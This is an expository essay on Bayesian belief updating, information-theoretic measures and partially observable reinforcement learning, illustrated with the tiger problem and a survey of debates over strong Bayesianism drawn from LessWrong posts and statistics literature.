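# Information theory, Bayesian belief and the limits of reinforcement learning agents

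## The agent, its environment and how information is measured

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents that learn how to act from the results of their actions. An agent can be a robot that finds its way through an office building, a program that plays chess, or an online shop that chooses which product to show a customer. Many agents see only part of their world. The robot may have a map of the building but still be unable to tell two similar corridors apart. Its information about the unseen part can come only from the assumptions it started with and its observations since then.

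Bayesian probability and information theory describe what an agent can know. In the Bayesian account, an agent's starting assumptions form a prior, the probabilities it assigns before observing anything. The agent updates these probabilities with Bayes' theorem after each observation, and the current probabilities are its belief about the state of the world. Information theory, which grew out of Claude Shannon's work on communication in the 1940s, measures uncertainty in bits. It can be used to calculate how much an observation reduces an agent's uncertainty and how much of the information gained a limited memory can keep.

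The computer scientist Roy Fox wrote his doctoral thesis on information theory in reinforcement learning. In 2012, while still working on it, he explained some of the ideas on the forum LessWrong under the name royf. One post, *The Perception-Action Cycle*, describes information theory as "a collection of statistical concepts, theorems and methods implied by strong Bayesianism". Strong Bayesianism is the view that Bayesian reasoning defines ideal rationality, and that we should understand real reasoners by comparing them with that ideal. "Implied" is too strong, because Shannon's theorems follow from the axioms of probability, and an engineer can apply them to the frequencies of letters in a telegram without holding any view about rational belief. The Bayesian interpretation applies when the probabilities are those of an agent that is unsure about its world.

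### The perception-action cycle

Fox divides the world into an agent and its environment, which is everything else. The two interact in turns. The agent begins with a belief, a probability for each possible state of the environment, and then goes through four phases again and again:

1. The agent makes an observation and updates its belief, ideally by Bayes' theorem. It now has more information about the environment.
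2. It uses the new information to revise its plan.
3. It carries out one step of the plan, a single action. The action changes the environment, so some of what the agent knew may no longer hold, and it has less information than before.
4. It predicts what it will observe next.

The prediction feeds directly into the next update, because Bayes' theorem compares how probable each possible state made the observation that actually arrived.

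Readers of the post disputed the idea that an agent loses information by acting. One pointed out that a blind person can act by tapping a cane on the floor and learn from the echoes where the furniture stands. Fox replied that the tap only sends something out, and that the echo is a separate event, an observation. The same reader added that knowledge goes stale with time, whether or not the agent does anything. For example, someone who shuts the door on a room with another person inside soon loses track of what the room looks like. This is a fair correction to the informal description, but the formal model already allows for it, because the world may change at every step and doing nothing can count as an action.

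### The model and its notation

The standard mathematical form of the cycle is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) presented it to artificial intelligence researchers, drawing on earlier work in operations research. The notation here follows *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Fox, 2016), but uses rewards instead of costs.

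| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Wₜ | World state: everything about the environment at time t that bears on its future |
| Oₜ | Observation: what the agent's senses deliver at time t |
| Mₜ | Memory state: whatever the agent carries from one moment to the next |
| Aₜ | Action: what the agent does at time t |
| p(Wₜ₊₁ ∣ Wₜ, Aₜ) | How the world changes: the probability of each next world state |
| σ(Oₜ ∣ Wₜ) | How the world appears: the probability of each observation |
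| q(Mₜ ∣ Mₜ₋₁, Oₜ) | How the agent updates its memory |
| π(Aₜ ∣ Mₜ) | How the agent chooses its action |

The vertical bar means "given". Nature fixes p and σ, while the designer chooses q and π. "Policy" usually refers to π, the rule for acting, though an agent's behaviour also depends on q. In *Reinforcement, Preference and Utility*, Fox adds that the agent does not choose q and π. The agent consists of those two rules, which have to serve the designer's preferences.

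"Markov" means that the next world state depends only on the present one and on the action. A photograph of a ball in flight does not meet this condition because it does not show which way the ball is moving. The ball's position and velocity together meet it. W must therefore include everything that bears on the future, including the rates at which things change. The model also assumes that the agent and the world strictly alternate. Fox defends this assumption in *Reinforcement Learning: A Non-Standard Introduction* with the example of a chess program that does no thinking during its opponent's turn. Where events do not come in turns, one can shorten the time steps until the assumption no longer matters.

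An agent needs memory because observations can be ambiguous. If the robot in the office building reacted only to its latest camera image, it would do the same thing in every corridor that looks the same. One natural content for its memory is the belief, which for a world state w is

Bₜ(w) = Pr(Wₜ = w ∣ O₁, …, Oₜ).

The agent can compute this step by step. It first works out where the world is likely to be after its action, by summing over the states in which the world may have been:

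B̂ₜ₊₁(w′) = Σ p(w′ ∣ w, Aₜ) Bₜ(w), with the sum over all w.

When the observation arrives, it multiplies each of these predicted probabilities by the probability of that observation, and rescales them so that they add up to one:

Bₜ₊₁(w′) = σ(Oₜ₊₁ ∣ w′) B̂ₜ₊₁(w′) / Σ σ(Oₜ₊₁ ∣ v) B̂ₜ₊₁(v), with the sum over all states v.

The calculation treats the agent's last action as known. An agent that chooses actions by a fixed rule can work out its last action from its memory, and one that chooses at random can store the action there.

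Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a row of four squares, in which square 3 is the goal. The agent recognises the goal but cannot tell the other squares apart. It starts with a probability of 1/3 on each of squares 1, 2 and 4, and tries to move east. The move works with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent west, and a wall at either end stops it leaving the row. The predicted probabilities for the four squares are 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300. The agent then observes that it is not at the goal, so the probability of square 3 drops to zero and the others grow in proportion, to 0.100, 0.450 and 0.450. After a second move east, again without reaching the goal, they are 0.100, 0.164 and 0.736. The agent now has a fairly good idea of where it is, although it has observed only that it was not at the goal after either move.

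### The tiger problem

Most of the calculations that follow use a smaller example from the same paper. An agent faces two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a large reward. The agent can open the left door, open the right door, or listen. Opening the safe door brings a reward of +10, opening the tiger's door −100, and listening −1. When the agent listens, it hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85 and on the wrong side with probability 0.15, whichever door the tiger is behind. After the agent opens a door, the problem starts again with the tiger behind a door picked at random. *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, an earlier paper by Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, has the same doors and the same 85% but gives no figures for the rewards, and describes the problem as a modified version of a classic one.

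In this problem, the sound depends on the agent's last action as well as on the tiger's location. After the agent opens a door, each of the two sounds has probability 0.5, so hearing one gives no information about where the tiger is. The rule σ(O ∣ W) still applies if W includes the agent's last action, but this requires more world states.

The agent begins with a belief of 0.5 for each door. Suppose that it listens and hears the tiger on the left. Listening does not move the tiger, so the prediction step changes nothing, and Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the tiger is on the left as

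0.85 × 0.5 / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85.

If the agent listens again and hears the same side, the probability rises to

0.85 × 0.85 / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) = 0.970.

If it instead hears a sound from the other side, the two sounds cancel and the belief returns to 0.5. Each sound from the left multiplies the odds in favour of the left door by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, and each sound from the right divides them by the same amount. Opening a door resets the agent's belief to 0.5 however long it had listened, which is an extreme case of the loss of information that Fox attributes to acting.

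### Reward, value and the Bayes-optimal policy

Reward is a number R(W, A) that the agent earns for taking action A when the world is in state W. The value of a policy is the total reward that one can expect from it:

V = E[R(W₁, A₁) + R(W₂, A₂) + … + R(Wₙ, Aₙ)],

where E stands for the average over everything that chance may bring. For tasks without a fixed end, it is common to multiply the reward at each later step by a further factor γ, a number below one. This comes to the same thing as supposing that the task stops after each step with probability 1 − γ, so γ = 0.95 corresponds to an expected life of 20 steps.

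*Reinforcement, Preference and Utility* gives a partial argument for maximising a sum of this kind. Fox starts from the theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern that anyone whose preferences between gambles are consistent in certain ways acts as if to maximise the expected value of some utility. He adds the assumption that the preferences concern the world and the actions but never the agent's memory. For example, perfect predictions of the stock market are worth nothing until somebody invests on them. He also assumes that the past does not alter preferences about the future. These assumptions give a utility that can be computed backwards in time, each step from the expected utility of the step after it, but they do not show that the utility is a plain sum of rewards. Fox admits that he bases the sum on the taste of researchers and on his intuition that better principles may one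 day support it.

In Fox's version, the agent may not see its reward, because R can depend on parts of the world that are hidden from it. The reward is then a score for the quality of the design. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) defines reward as a function of the agent's own actions and observations, so the agent can always calculate its reward. The choice of definition affects how much the agent can learn from its reward.

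An agent that is unsure about its world cannot look for the policy that is best in the world as it really is. It can look for the policy that is best on average over the worlds it considers possible. If θ stands for whatever the agent does not know at the start, the Bayes-optimal policy is the one with the highest value of

Σ Pr(θ) V(θ), with the sum over all possible θ,

where Pr(θ) is the agent's prior and V(θ) is the value that the policy would have if θ were true. Someone who saw where the tiger went could open the safe door immediately and collect 10. The Bayes-optimal policy cannot match that, because it has to work from a prior of 0.5. It is optimal relative to the prior, and a different prior can make a different policy optimal.

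The definition also determines, in principle, how much effort an agent should put into learning. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an online shop that does not know how customers will respond to its suggestions. The shop can suggest the product that currently looks most profitable or try another whose appeal is uncertain. A Bayes-optimal policy values what the shop would learn from a customer's response by how much that knowledge is expected to raise later profits, so it needs no separate rule for when to experiment.

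A POMDP can represent an agent's ignorance of how its world works, even though the belief update uses p and σ, by making the unknowns part of the hidden world state. When a reader of *The Bayesian Agent* (2012) raised this difficulty, royf replied with the example of a Mars rover. Its designers know the gravity on Mars and can build it into the rover's software. They do not know how hard the wind will blow at the landing site, so they treat the wind as part of the hidden state and give the rover a prior for it, along with probabilities for how quickly it changes.

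The same method works for a feature that never changes. The pair (W, θ) replaces the world state W, where θ is the unknown feature, and the rule p changes W but not θ. Suppose the agent in front of the two doors does not know whether its hearing is right 85% of the time or only 65%, and gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. There are now four possible states instead of two, one for each combination of door and hearing. The agent listens twice, and both sounds come from the same side. This happens 74.5% of the time with the better hearing and 54.5% of the time with the worse, so the probability that the agent has the better hearing rises from 0.50 to 0.58. The same two sounds also give it information about where the tiger is. When the agent opens a door, the tiger moves, but the agent keeps what it has learned about its hearing. Adding θ makes the space of possible beliefs larger, which,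 as royf remarks, makes learning harder.

### Surprise, entropy and mutual information

The surprise of an event with probability P is −log₂ P bits. An event with a probability of 1/8 has a surprise of 3 bits, and an event that is certain has a surprise of 0 bits.

The entropy of a random quantity X is its average surprise:

H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x), with the sum over all values x.

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 85% of the time has an entropy of 0.61 bits. Entropy is in bits when the logarithm is base 2 and in nats when it is natural. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

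The mutual information between two quantities is the average reduction in the entropy of one that comes from learning the other:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X ∣ Y),

where H(X ∣ Y) is the entropy that X has left, on average, once Y is known. The suit of a card from a shuffled pack has an entropy of 2 bits. Learning that the card is red leaves 1 bit, so colour and suit share 1 bit of mutual information. The measure is symmetric: X contains as much information about Y as Y does about X.

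The KL divergence (named after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler) is the average extra surprise of someone who expects the distribution Q when P is true:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)].

Someone who expects 75% heads from a fair coin has, on average, an extra 0.21 bit of surprise per toss. KL divergence is not symmetric, and it is infinite for anyone who assigned zero probability to something that can happen. Mutual information is the average KL divergence between an agent's beliefs after an observation and its beliefs before it.

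In the tiger problem, the agent starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about which door the tiger is behind. After one listen, it assigns a probability of 0.85 to one side, and the entropy of that belief is 0.61 bit, so one listen provides 0.39 bit of information on average. A single observation can still leave the agent less certain than it was. If an agent with a belief of 0.85 then hears the tiger on the other side, its uncertainty rises from 0.61 bit back to 1 bit. Mutual information is never negative, so such increases in uncertainty cannot outweigh the reductions on average.

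All these quantities depend on whose probabilities are used to calculate them. The person who put the tiger behind the left door has no uncertainty about where it is, while the agent outside has one bit. In the discussion under *The Perception-Action Cycle*, Fox says that entropy exists only for a viewer, not in the environment.

One theorem about mutual information recurs in most results on agents of this kind. Suppose that Z depends on X only through Y, as a copy of a copy depends on the original only through the first copy. The data processing inequality states that

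I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

Processing Y cannot produce more information about X than Y already contains. For example, an agent that cannot hear the tiger might rely on a partner who listens once and, one time in ten, reports the opposite side from the one they heard. The report is right 78% of the time and carries 0.24 bit of information about the tiger's location, compared with 0.39 bit in what the partner heard. The agent cannot recover the missing 0.15 bit by analysing the report further. Likewise, an agent builds its memory from observations, so the memory can never hold more information about the world than those observations did.

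The inequality also settles the dispute about whether acting can add to what an agent knows. For any given action, past observations are related to the next world state only through the present one, so they cannot carry more information about the next state than about the present one. A reader had offered Fox a counterexample in which an agent switches on an electromagnet that always turns a hidden magnetised coin heads up. The reader is right that the agent's uncertainty about the coin falls from 1 bit to zero without any observation, but the agent's past observations carry no more information about the coin than they did before. The agent is certain because it knows what the magnet does, which was already part of the rule p.

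Lu and colleagues recall that communication engineers followed Shannon's maxim of "information first, then computation". Shannon established in the 1940s how much a channel could carry, algorithms that reached those limits came in the 1960s, and practical versions followed in the 1990s. Reinforcement learning, they argue, mostly took the opposite order. They also note that a communication system exists to move bits, while bits are useful to an agent only for the reward they help it earn. This raises three questions about an agent: what it can know from its prior and its observations, how much reward it can earn by acting on that knowledge, and how much of the best policy a real machine can compute. The last question arises because planning in a POMDP is, as Fox notes, provably hard.

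## What strong Bayesianism claims and how it is defended

In *Bayes a kinda sorta masterpost*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2017) distinguishes two views called Bayesianism. A weak Bayesian thinks that Bayesian methods are powerful tools and often the right ones for the job. A strong Bayesian thinks that they are the only correct way to do statistics, science and every other kind of inference from experience. On the strong view, any method that works does so because it is implicitly Bayesian, whether or not its users know it. nostalgebraist names as strong Bayesians the physicist E. T. Jaynes and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher whose essays shaped LessWrong.

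The statistician Andrew Gelman is closer to the weak view. In *Economists argue about Bayes* (2013), he writes that many of the best statistical methods, whatever they are called, work by combining a lot of information and modelling the variation in it.

In its fullest form, strong Bayesianism makes four claims:

1. A reasoner's degrees of belief should be probabilities.
2. They should change by Bayes' theorem when new evidence arrives.
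3. The prior should be the distribution with the greatest entropy among those that fit what the reasoner already knows. This is the maximum entropy principle.
4. The best way to understand an imperfect reasoner is to compare it with an ideal one that meets these standards.

Someone can accept some of these claims and reject others. Fox says that his strong version of Bayesianism entails the maximum entropy principle, but many Bayesians let each person choose a prior. Objective Bayesianism is the view that people may not choose their priors freely. Williamson and Landes (2013), in *Objective Bayesianism and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, state its three norms: beliefs should be probabilities, they should match any evidence about physical probabilities, and they should otherwise be as even as possible between the alternatives. *Invariant Equivocation*, a philosophical paper on the third norm,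 describes objective Bayesianism as still a minority view, whose few advocates disagree about what "as even as possible" means.

### Cox's theorem

In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox argued that probability is the only consistent way to extend logic to uncertain statements. Jaynes later built his own account on this argument. Its premises are:

- A single number represents how plausible a statement is, given what the reasoner knows.
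- The plausibility of "not A" depends only on the plausibility of A.
- The plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of B and the plausibility of A given B.
- Two correct ways of working out the same plausibility give the same answer.
- Plausibilities vary smoothly, without jumps or gaps.

Let F be the rule that combines two plausibilities into the plausibility of "A and B". A reasoner can work out "A and B and C" by joining A and B first, or B and C first. The answers agree only if

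F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z)).

Multiplication meets this condition. Cox proved that every smooth solution is multiplication on some scale, just as adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers. On the right scale, the rule for "and" becomes P(A and B) = P(A ∣ B) P(B), and the rule for "not" becomes P(A) + P(not A) = 1. Writing the product in both orders gives P(A ∣ B) P(B) = P(B ∣ A) P(A), and dividing by P(B) gives Bayes' theorem.

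Most critics reject the premise that a single number can represent plausibility. Someone may assign 50% both to heads on a coin they have tossed a thousand times and to a claim in a language they cannot read, but the two states of mind are quite different. Theories of imprecise probability use a range of numbers for the second case. Joseph Halpern also showed in 1999 that the conclusion can fail for a reasoner who considers only finitely many statements, so the argument needs the premise about gaps.

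Cox's theorem supports the claim that beliefs should be probabilities and, less directly, the claim that they should be updated on evidence. Cox's plausibilities are always relative to some information, so a reasoner who learns only E moves to the plausibilities given E. This step assumes that the reasoner should keep its earlier conditional plausibilities. The theorem relates plausibilities to one another but doesn't provide starting values.

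### The Dutch book arguments

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued in the 1920s and 1930s that anyone whose beliefs break the rules of probability would accept such a set. They assumed that an agent who believes a statement to degree 0.6 regards 0.6 as a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if the statement is true. They also assumed that the agent will buy or sell any combination of tickets at the prices it considers fair.

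Suppose an agent in the tiger problem assigns a probability of 0.6 to the tiger being behind each of the two doors. For each door, it buys a ticket that pays 1 if the tiger is there, at a price of 0.60. The tickets cost 1.20 in total and exactly one pays out, so the agent loses 0.20 wherever the tiger is. A set of bets that guarantees a loss like this is a Dutch book. In the 1950s, John Kemeny and others proved the converse, that no Dutch book exists against beliefs that obey the rules of probability.

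One objection is that the agent can refuse to bet. It can also buy tickets only at 0.40 or less and sell them only at 0.60 or more, in which case its beliefs resemble a range more than a single number. Defenders answer that the bets only reveal a fault the agent already has, because an agent that would pay 1.20 for a guaranteed payment of 1 has valued the same thing in two incompatible ways.

David Lewis extended the argument to updating. Before listening, the agent gives a probability of 0.85 to the tiger being on the left if the sound comes from the left. Suppose that its rule for updating is more timid and takes it only to 0.75. A bookmaker who knows this can do the following:

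1. Sell the agent, for 0.85, a ticket that pays 1 if the tiger is on the left, with a refund if the sound comes from the right.
2. Sell it, for 0.05, a ticket that pays 0.10 if the sound comes from the left.
3. If the sound does come from the left, buy back the ticket on the tiger for 0.75.

The agent considers each price fair at the time, but it ends up 0.05 poorer whichever side the sound comes from. If the sound comes from the left, it loses 0.10 on the tiger and gains 0.05 on the sound. If the sound comes from the right, it gets its refund and loses the 0.05.

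The bookmaker has to know the agent's rule in advance, and Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the bookmaker therefore cannot plan bets against an agent with no fixed rule. The argument also assumes that the agent will be certain of what it heard. It therefore supports Bayesian updating for an agent that settles in advance how it will respond to clear evidence. It does not restrict the prior. An agent that starts at 0.9 instead of 0.5 is just as safe from the bookmaker if it updates by Bayes' theorem.

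### Wald's complete class theorem

The statistician Abraham Wald compared rules for turning observations into decisions, without assuming anything about beliefs. One rule dominates another if it does at least as well in every world state and better in at least one. Wald proved in the 1940s that, for finitely many world states and under some technical conditions, every rule that no other rule dominates is Bayes-optimal under some prior.

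Suppose the agent must listen exactly once and then open a door. Leaving out the cost of listening, which is the same for every rule, the expected rewards are:

| Rule | Tiger on the left | Tiger on the right | Best if the prior for "left" is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the door away from the sound | −6.5 | −6.5 | between 0.15 and 0.85 |
| Always open the left door | −100 | +10 | below 0.15 |
| Always open the right door | +10 | −100 | above 0.85 |
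| Open the door the sound came from | −83.5 | −83.5 | never |

The rule in the last row is clearly bad, because opening the door away from the sound does better wherever the tiger is. No rule dominates any of the other three. An agent that opens the left door whatever it hears passes Wald's test because it behaves like a Bayesian who was already confident that the tiger was on the right. *The trouble with Bayes (draft)* has a similar example, in which someone starts out 99.9999% sure that a coin is fair, and their best rule is always to declare it fair.

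Wald's theorem supports the claims about probability and updating only as descriptions of behaviour. An agent that avoids dominated rules acts as if it had a prior and updated it, but it need not have beliefs or calculate anything. The theorem also requires somebody to list the possible world states and the reward of each action in each one, which is often the hardest part of a real decision.

All three arguments leave the choice of prior open. In the discussion under *The Bayesian Agent*, royf agrees that there is no unique justifiable prior, but says that a prior and a set of observations together determine exactly one Bayesian belief. He imagines 100 recording studios, each in use half the time. A red light means that a session is on, except at one studio, where it means that there is no session. Three people stand outside that studio and see the red light. One does not know what the light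 means and keeps a belief of 50% that there is a session. Another knows that one studio in 100 is reversed, but not which, and moves to 99%. The third knows that this studio is the reversed one, and is sure that there is no session. All three have updated correctly. A reader replied that somebody is still updating in the wrong direction, even if nobody knows who. That is true, and Bayes' theorem alone cannot identify the person.

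### The maximum entropy principle

The maximum entropy principle is an attempt to fill this gap. Jaynes proposed it in 1957 as an estimate that is "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information", a phrase quoted in *Information Theory and Maximum Entropy Inference*. In his best-known example, someone has thrown a die many times and reports only that the average was 4.5, where a fair die would give 3.5. The problem is to assign a probability to each face on the next throw.

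Many distributions have an average of 4.5. One of them gives 0.5 to the four and 0.5 to the five, but it rules out the other faces for no reason. Jaynes chose the distribution with the greatest entropy among those with the right average. Calculus shows that it has the form

P(x) = rˣ / (r + r² + r³ + r⁴ + r⁵ + r⁶),

so that each face is more probable than the one below it by the same factor r. An average of 4.5 requires r ≈ 1.45, and the probabilities from one to six are 0.054, 0.079, 0.114, 0.165, 0.240 and 0.347. Their entropy is 2.33 bits, compared with 2.58 bits for a fair die and 1 bit for the distribution on four and five alone.

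One objection is that the answer depends on how one describes the possibilities. Suppose a robot takes between one and two minutes to cross a corridor of 100 metres, and nothing else is known. If every time is equally probable, the chance that it takes less than a minute and a half is 1/2. Equivalently, its speed is between 50 and 100 metres a minute, but if every speed is equally probable, the same chance is 2/3. Each distribution has the greatest possible entropy for its own description.

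The usual fix is to start from a reference distribution Q and, among the distributions that fit the constraints, choose the P with the smallest KL divergence D(P ‖ Q). Changing the description then changes P and Q together, so the answer stays the same. *Unification of Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Inference via Plausible Reasoning* (Toda, 2011) derives both this principle and Bayes' rule from a modified version of Jaynes's axioms. But somebody still has to choose Q, which is itself a prior.

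Another objection is that the principle can conflict with Bayesian updating. *Maximum entropy and Bayesian updating* (2006) gives an example from the statistician Robert Kass. An agent knows that the average of a die is 3.5, so maximum entropy gives each face 1/6. The agent then learns that the next throw is odd. Bayes' theorem gives 1/3 each to one, three and five. Maximizing entropy over the odd numbers while keeping the average at 3.5 instead gives about 0.22, 0.32 and 0.47. A defender can reply that 3.5 was the average before the agent learned that the throw was odd, and there is no reason to keep it afterwards. This reply restricts the principle to choosing a prior and leaves all later learning to Bayes' theorem.

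Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony found a conflict in 1971 that this restriction does not obviously remove. Suppose an agent gives each face of the die 1/6 and expects to be told the die's average. Under the rules of probability, its present belief must equal the average of the beliefs it may hold afterwards, weighted by how probable each is. In the maximum entropy distribution for any average other than 3.5, however, the one and the six together are more probable than the three and the four together. For an average of 4.5, the figures are 0.40 and 0.28. The difference is proportional to

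r + r⁶ − r³ − r⁴ = r(1 − r²)(1 − r³),

which is positive for every positive r except 1. No mixture of such distributions can bring all six faces back to 1/6. The agent's beliefs are consistent only if it was certain from the start that the average would be 3.5.

Defenders of Jaynes reply that "the average is 4.5" is a constraint on the probabilities, and that the agent never assigned a probability to it. This does not fit Jaynes's own example very well, because the average there comes from counting spots over many throws, and the agent can assign a probability to that result as to any other event. A Bayesian who is certain that the die is fair and the throws are independent will give each face 1/6 on the next throw, whatever the average was. One who suspects that the die is loaded will give an answer that depends on which kinds of loading they thought likely. The maximum entropy principle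 is a reasonable way to choose a simple prior, but these objections make it hard to accept as a requirement of rationality.

### What information theory adds

The connection between entropy and belief does not depend on the maximum entropy principle. Suppose a forecaster announces a distribution Q and then pays a penalty of −log₂ Q(x) when x happens. This is the logarithmic loss, and it equals the forecaster's surprise. If the true distribution is P, the average loss is

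−Σ P(x) log₂ Q(x) = H(P) + D(P ‖ Q).

KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when Q equals P, so the forecaster minimizes average loss by announcing P. That minimum loss is the entropy H(P). Mutual information is how much the minimum falls when the forecaster sees an observation first.

In the tiger problem, hearing one sound lowers the smallest possible average loss from 1 bit to 0.61 bits. A forecaster who hears one sound and announces a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.85 has an average loss of 1.01 bits, slightly worse than announcing 0.5 without listening.

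Like every other bound on bits, these results are theorems about probabilities and do not depend on any view about rational belief. Strong Bayesianism adds a claim about how an agent ought to think. If P is the belief that an agent should have, the bounds show how well an ideal reasoner in its position can expect to do, and any further loss is a fault in the agent. That expectation is calculated from the agent's own prior, so if the prior is bad, the actual loss can be much greater.

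Logarithmic loss also gives a better argument for the maximum entropy principle than the claim that the principle is noncommittal. For Jaynes's die, the surprise of each face under the maximum entropy distribution changes by a fixed amount from one face to the next, so the average surprise depends only on the average throw. Forecasting with this distribution therefore gives an average loss of 2.33 bits however the die is loaded, as long as the average throw is 4.5. Any other forecast has a higher average loss for at least one such loading. This makes maximum entropy the cautious choice for someone who is scored by logarithmic loss and wants to limit the worst case, but the cautious forecast need not match what that person has reason to believe.

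### Yudkowsky's argument that Bayes is a law

Yudkowsky is mainly concerned with the Bayesian ideal as a standard for imperfect reasoners. In *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking*, which readers of nostalgebraist quote at length, he contrasts two characters. One sees statistics as a box of tools for different jobs and suspects anyone who claims that a single method is always best. The other answers that Bayes' theorem describes the best possible update even when nobody can compute it. Similarly, engineers cannot build a Carnot engine, the ideal heat engine of thermodynamics, but its efficiency still limits every heat engine they can build. Yudkowsky complains that the first character mistakes the claim about Bayes' theorem for an instruction to carry out a Bayesian calculation every time.

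Yudkowsky's evidence is the family of theorems described above, which derive the same rules from different premises. In *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, he follows Jaynes in stressing that Bayesian results are mathematical theorems. Yudkowsky's position also goes further than the theorems do. According to *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian*, he holds that a method of reasoning is good only to the extent that it approximates the Bayesian ideal, so Einstein could not have been right unless his reasoning had a Bayesian component.

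The comparison with Carnot is partly apt. Wald's theorem resembles a limit on engines, because for any rule outside the Bayesian class there is one inside it that is at least as good in every world state. However, the limit on an engine depends on two temperatures that anyone can measure, while the best update depends on a prior that differs from person to person. The theorems also don't show that a reasoner improves by becoming more like the ideal in one respect. As a counterexample, Fox writes that a perfect agent can update on an observation and then forget it, but that people should not, because they update poorly and need the original data to correct their mistakes.

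Fox also disagrees with Yudkowsky about which ideal to use. If someone makes a sensible prediction that turns out wrong, Fox would judge it by what the person knew at the time or could have learned with reasonable effort. He thinks a being that can predict the future perfectly is no standard at all for an agent with limits.

### The criticisms of nostalgebraist and Ngo

nostalgebraist's central objection is that most real problems do not come in the form that the theorems require. The theorems assume a complete list of hypotheses, together with all the logical relations between them. A person knows countless such relations but cannot write them all down. For example, someone asked separately might give 98% to "California will be a US state in 2100" and 98% to "the United States will exist in 2100". They know that the first statement implies the second, but they may not think of it when they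 answer. In such a case, nostalgebraist argues, there is often no fact about whether the person followed the laws of probability. Putting a problem into the required form also takes time and effort, and whether that is worthwhile is a further decision.

One reader replied that Bayes' theorem can correct the two probabilities. The method treats the statements as independent, rules out the possibility that California is a state of a country that does not exist, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. This gives 97.96% for California and 99.96% for the United States.

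nostalgebraist tested this method on longer chains, in which each statement implies the next. With every statement starting at 70%, the last one rises to 95% in a chain of three, 99% in a chain of five and 99.988% in a chain of ten. The person has learned nothing about the world, and has only noticed more implications. The reader answered that somebody who picks out such chains is selecting the evidence, and that a good Bayesian allows for this possibility. But to allow for it, the person would need a prior over how implications come to their attention, which is even harder to write down than the original problem.

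Another reader defended a more modest use of Bayes. Even without a single correct prior, one can start from a range of plausible priors and see whether the evidence brings the resulting beliefs close together. The rules can also reveal mistakes, since someone who expects their belief to rise on average has made an error. Before listening for the tiger, for example, the agent knows its belief in "left" will become 0.85 or 0.15 with equal probability, which averages to 0.5, its present belief. This reader called strong Bayesianism a straw man, but also thought Jaynes had been too ambitious in treating maximum entropy as a principle of knowledge instead of a useful tool.

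The AI researcher Richard Ngo makes a different argument against the ideal in *Against strong bayesianism* (2020). He imagines a machine with a table that lists the best action for every sequence of inputs over the next million years. The machine would act perfectly without doing anything like thinking, so studying it would teach us little about intelligence. Ngo says the same of an ideal Bayesian that considers every possible computer program as a description of the universe, because simulating all possible worlds is different from reasoning.

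He also shows that the advice "be more Bayesian" has odd results when taken literally. An ideal Bayesian gains nothing from predicting a result in advance, because it can update just as well afterwards, but a real scientist should make the prediction because it guards against inventing an explanation later. Ngo still accepts that beliefs are numbers that depend on a prior and on evidence, and that we should judge them with a scoring rule such as logarithmic loss. He thinks that this idea, and advice such as starting from base rates, do not depend on a proof that the Bayesian ideal is optimal.

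John Wentworth's *How We Picture Bayesian Agents* (2024) replies to the first argument. A Bayesian agent is usually defined by its behavior, so it need not go through every possible world one by one, and its internal workings may be quite different. This answers the charge that a Bayesian must be a giant simulator, but it leaves open how much one can learn about the internal workings from the definition.

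A reader of Ngo's post gave a practical example. A large corporation's spelling checker combined a prior with evidence, though nobody there remembered this. The reader noticed that the code raised the two parts to different powers for no apparent reason. The difference resulted from a faulty test that used some of the training data. Correcting the test made the powers equal and improved the checker. Bayesian theory helped an engineer find the fault, but any statistician would recognise that kind of fault, and the final powers still differed from the value of 1 that Bayes' theorem prescribes.

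In a later post, *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, Ngo rejects the assumption that the objects of belief are statements that are either true or false. "The Earth is a sphere" is roughly true, but it implies that every point on the surface is equally far from the centre, which is false because the Earth has mountains. He argues that people reason mostly with models, which can be closer to or further from the truth. On this view, Bayesianism covers the special case in which someone has already constructed all the relevant hypotheses and exactly one of them is true, but it offers little help with constructing them. Ngo remarks that if every doctorate in fundamental physics had supplied even one usable bit of evidence about quantum gravity, physicists would have solved the problem long ago.

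One reader replies to Ngo that degrees of truth are the wrong solution. If someone says a shop is "500 metres away", the size of the error matters, and it is measured in metres. A Bayesian can model that error and assign it a probability. This works well for approximations. But the same reader agrees that Bayesianism explains little about where good models come from, and this part of Ngo's criticism still holds.

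### Radical probabilism

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey kept the claim that beliefs should be probabilities and relaxed the one about updating. Bayes' theorem requires the agent to become certain of its evidence. In practice a sound may be so faint that the agent is not sure where it came from. Jeffrey's rule covers this case:

P′(H) = P(H ∣ E) P′(E) + P(H ∣ not E) P′(not E),

where P is the old belief and P′ the new one. Suppose the agent in front of the doors comes to think, with a probability of 0.8, that it heard a sound from the left. Its belief that the tiger is on the left becomes 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.71. If the agent is certain about the sound, the rule gives 0.85, the same as Bayes' theorem.

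Jeffrey's rule does not specify where the 0.8 should come from. An orthodox Bayesian would treat the faint impression itself as the observation and ask how probable it would be with the tiger behind each door. Bayes' theorem then applies, but only if the agent can describe its impression and had assigned probabilities to it beforehand.

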